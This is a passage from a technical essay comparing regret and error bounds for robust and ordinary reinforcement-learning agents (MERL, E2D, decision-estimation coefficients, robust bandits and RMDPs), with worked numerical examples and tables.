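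Suppose a bandit has two arms, and each arm's chance of a reward can have any of 1,024 values. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, hypotheses. Even without constants, N/ε² is above a million for every ε up to 1, so the bound gives no information about the first million rounds. With the constants from MERL's proof, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps, or 670 years at a million steps per second.

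E2D's regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With 2²⁰ hypotheses and δ equal to one in a million, β is ln(2 · 2²⁰/δ), or about 28. The regret bound for a million rounds, constants included, is then about 37,000. With only two hypotheses, it would be about 29,000.

The difference comes from how much the agent learns from one round. A single pull of arm 1 is evidence about all 2²⁰ hypotheses, and E2D's estimator uses it to update all of them. MERL scores only two models in each exploration phase, and its proof covers the case where evidence against one model is not evidence against any other. The example with N arms is close to that case.

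Without constants, the bounds for a million rounds compare as follows, where A is the number of arms:

| | Error bound for a general class | Classical DEC | Robust DEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | N^(1/3) · T^(2/3), or √(NT) scale by scale | √(AT ln N) | √(AT ln N) + √T |
| 100 arms, 100 hypotheses | 88,000, or 20,000 scale by scale | 21,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 arms, 2²⁰ hypotheses | no information | 5,300 | 6,300 |

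The classical DEC already has the logarithm, so credal sets are not the reason for it. The logarithm comes from measuring how the hypotheses are related instead of only counting them. Foster and colleagues report that the DEC recovers essentially all the known lower bounds and hardness results in reinforcement learning.

In repeated rounds, the DEC approach also never gives a much worse bound than counting models. For any class of N models, the agent can restrict itself to N actions, one that is best under each model, so the fuzzy DEC is at most that of a bandit with N arms, 2ε√N. The fuzzy DEC can be far smaller if there are fewer arms than models or the models share parameters.

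An optimistic agent's bound also doesn't have to grow with the number of hypotheses. UBEV is optimistic and its class contains infinitely many MDPs, but its regret bound depends on the numbers of states, actions and steps. Sunehag and Hutter's laws have a similar effect in the deterministic theory. A deterministic version of the two-armed problem would have 2,048 laws instead of about a million environments.

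The general error bound covers problems that the DEC bounds do not, because it allows a single endless history with no restarts. The table shows how much looser the bound is when the agent doesn't need that generality.

### What robustness costs

Replacing ordinary models with robust ones adds very little to the general regret bound. Giving half of the estimator's starting wealth to the pessimist adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to β. The optimism term adds about 6,900 to the bound of 37,000 in the two-armed example. The term would be at least as large for ordinary models if the agent's rewards were also calculated from its guess, because accuracy alone would then limit the overestimate only to √(2Tβ), or about 7,500.

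Apart from the weaker benchmark, the main disadvantage is that nature can hide information. To separate it from the ordinary difficulty of learning, suppose nature always responds to an action with the distribution in the credal set that has the lowest expected reward. This gives an ordinary model whose best action earns exactly the maximin value, so the agent's regret on the robust model equals its ordinary regret in this environment. Any lower bound for the class of ordinary models formed this way is therefore also a lower bound for the robust class.

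Nature can sometimes cause more regret by giving rewards above the guaranteed mean. In the earlier example with unit vectors in 100 dimensions, if nature always gives exactly the guaranteed mean, the problem is an ordinary linear bandit, with regret of order 100√T, or 100,000 over a million rounds. If nature instead hides the good arms by giving a reward of 1/2 on nearly all the others, the agent has less than a 10% chance of finding a better arm in a million tries, so its expected regret is at least 450,000.

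Kosoy's restriction to linear equations prevents this kind of concealment, and the remaining penalty appears in the geometric factors. The factor (1/sine + 1) · R · √W in the bound for robust linear bandits is at most 4 for ordinary linear bandits, but it can be as high as 54 for the doctor who prescribes several drugs. The lower bounds in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* rule out removing R or the sine altogether, but they don't show that the factor has to be this large.

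### How close the upper and lower bounds are

The table leaves out constants and logarithms unless they are the point of the comparison. In the first row, ℓ is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards are worth at most ε.

| | Upper bound | Best lower bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, N deterministic environments | Nℓ errors | About Nℓ/2 errors | Factor of about 2 |
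| MERL, N stochastic environments | N/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log² | N/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log(1/δ), which Lattimore and Hutter raised to log(N/δ) in 2014 | Logarithms and a very large constant |
| General robust bound, DEC of order ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | A power of T |
| Robust bandits with A arms | √(AT) | √(AT) | A constant |
| Robust linear bandits | Z · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WT) | Z√T, from ordinary linear bandits | Powers of R, W and the sine |
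| RMDPs | H√(S³AT) | √(SAT), from ordinary MDPs | A factor of S and a power of H |

**Deterministic optimism.** Sunehag and Hutter say that a linear dependence on the number of environments is the best possible in general. The earlier example of 100 corridors shows that the factor ℓ is also necessary. Any deterministic agent tries the corridors in some order, and in one of the environments the right corridor comes last. Each step in a wrong corridor is an error if the agent will lose more than ε in value from the next wrong corridor. When ε(1−γ) is small, this condition holds for corridors up to about ℓ/2 steps long. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the longest such corridors have 223 steps, and every deterministic agent makes about 22,000 errors in at least one environment, compared with the theorem's upper bound of about 46,000.

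**Stochastic environments.** The exponents in MERL's bound are right for the hardest class of N environments, and BayesExp closes most of the remaining gap. But for the two-armed bandit with 2²⁰ hypotheses, MERL's bound is too high by many orders of magnitude.

**The general robust bound.** Appel and Kosoy's lower bound is far below their upper bound unless the DEC shrinks very slowly, but the argument about nature's worst responses often gives a tighter one. If the ordinary models formed from those responses have a classical DEC of order ε^(1/2), the lower bound of Foster and colleagues gives T^(3/4), which matches the upper bound. Their bound also applies when the DEC is of order ε, where Appel and Kosoy's does not, and gives √T in that case. The gap in the table therefore matters mainly for classes that are hard because nature can hide information.

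When there are few arms, an agent can do without hypotheses. Algorithms for adversarial bandits have regret of order √(AT) against the best fixed arm, and they also work for robust models. If M is true, the arm that M recommends has an expected reward of at least v(M) after every history, so an agent that does nearly as well as that arm earns nearly T · v(M). The matching lower bound comes from ordinary bandits. Kosoy and Pathak make a related point about smoothed online learning, where the learner knows the credal set in advance and is compared with the best hypothesis in hindsight. They call the worst-case value of the true hypothesis an easier target. Hypotheses become valuable when there are too many arms to try, as in linear bandits and RMDPs.

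The known lower bound for ordinary linear bandits shows that Z√T is the right rate up to logarithmic factors when the geometric factors are constant. It does not cover classes with a small sine or a large R.

Dann and colleagues' regret bound for ordinary MDPs has a leading term of H²√(SAT), which they describe as optimal in S, A and T. Their rewards can add up to H per episode, so we divide by H to match Appel and Kosoy's scale, which gives H√(SAT). The bound for robust MDPs (RMDPs) is S times as large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a billion episodes, the robust bound is about 0.014 per episode and the ordinary one is about 0.0015.

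The extra factor of S arises because the estimator has to learn roughly S numbers for each combination of step and state. UBEV removes a factor of S from the sample complexity, or √S from the regret, by estimating the average value of the next state directly instead of first estimating all the transition probabilities. A similar improvement might be possible for RMDPs, but there the value of the next state depends on what nature can do later, which the agent also has to learn.

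### Countable classes

For countable classes, the optimistic agent's bound of N(t) + C errors gives a rate only in deterministic environments, and learnability in the limit gives no rate for robust agents.

In repeated rounds, however, Appel and Kosoy's proof seems to give a rate for some countable classes. They give every hypothesis the same starting wealth, but the accuracy argument works just as well with unequal shares. If a hypothesis starts with wealth s, its inaccuracy bound is ln(1/(sδ)). The k-th hypothesis on an infinite list could start with 1/(2k(k+1)), so that all of them together own half the wealth. E2D would then need a separate deletion limit for each hypothesis, and its regret on M would be at most about

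(T + β(M)/ε²) · dec^f_ε(H) + α.

The thousandth hypothesis has almost the same starting wealth as each of the 2²⁰ hypotheses in the two-armed problem, so with the same DEC and ε, its regret bound over a million rounds is again about 37,000. For the millionth hypothesis, the bound is about 44,000. By comparison, an optimistic agent that admits √t environments by step t doesn't consider the thousandth environment until about step 1,000,000.

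Part of this advantage comes from solving an easier problem. The optimistic agent's list may include environments that behave differently at every step, such as the hidden lists of binary digits. A robust model has the same credal sets in every round, so it can describe such an environment only by leaving those digits unspecified. The calculation also requires the whole countable class to have a small DEC, and not every class does.

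### Computing time

None of these rates accounts for computing time. For general environments, planning alone can take time exponential in the horizon. MERL must compute an optimal policy for every surviving model, then evaluate each policy in each model. With 100 models, that is up to 10,000 evaluations per decision. The optimistic agent needs fewer comparisons but has the same planning problem.

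E2D is practical when the lists of actions and hypotheses are both short. For a fixed penalty γ in the offset DEC, the best distribution over actions solves a linear program with one variable per action and one constraint per hypothesis. In the two-armed problem, the estimator would make about 10¹² wealth updates over a million rounds, which is feasible on a computer. But E2D's statistical advantage is greatest in structured problems, such as the doctor's problem and RMDPs, where these lists are far too long to compute with.

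UBEV avoids listing policies because, in an ordinary MDP, the best way to continue depends only on the current state and step. It works backwards from the end of the episode and compares the actions in each state. This takes about HS²A multiplications per episode, or 2,000 with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps.

Among robust models, linear robust bandits also have an efficient algorithm with √T regret, while for RMDPs the question is open.
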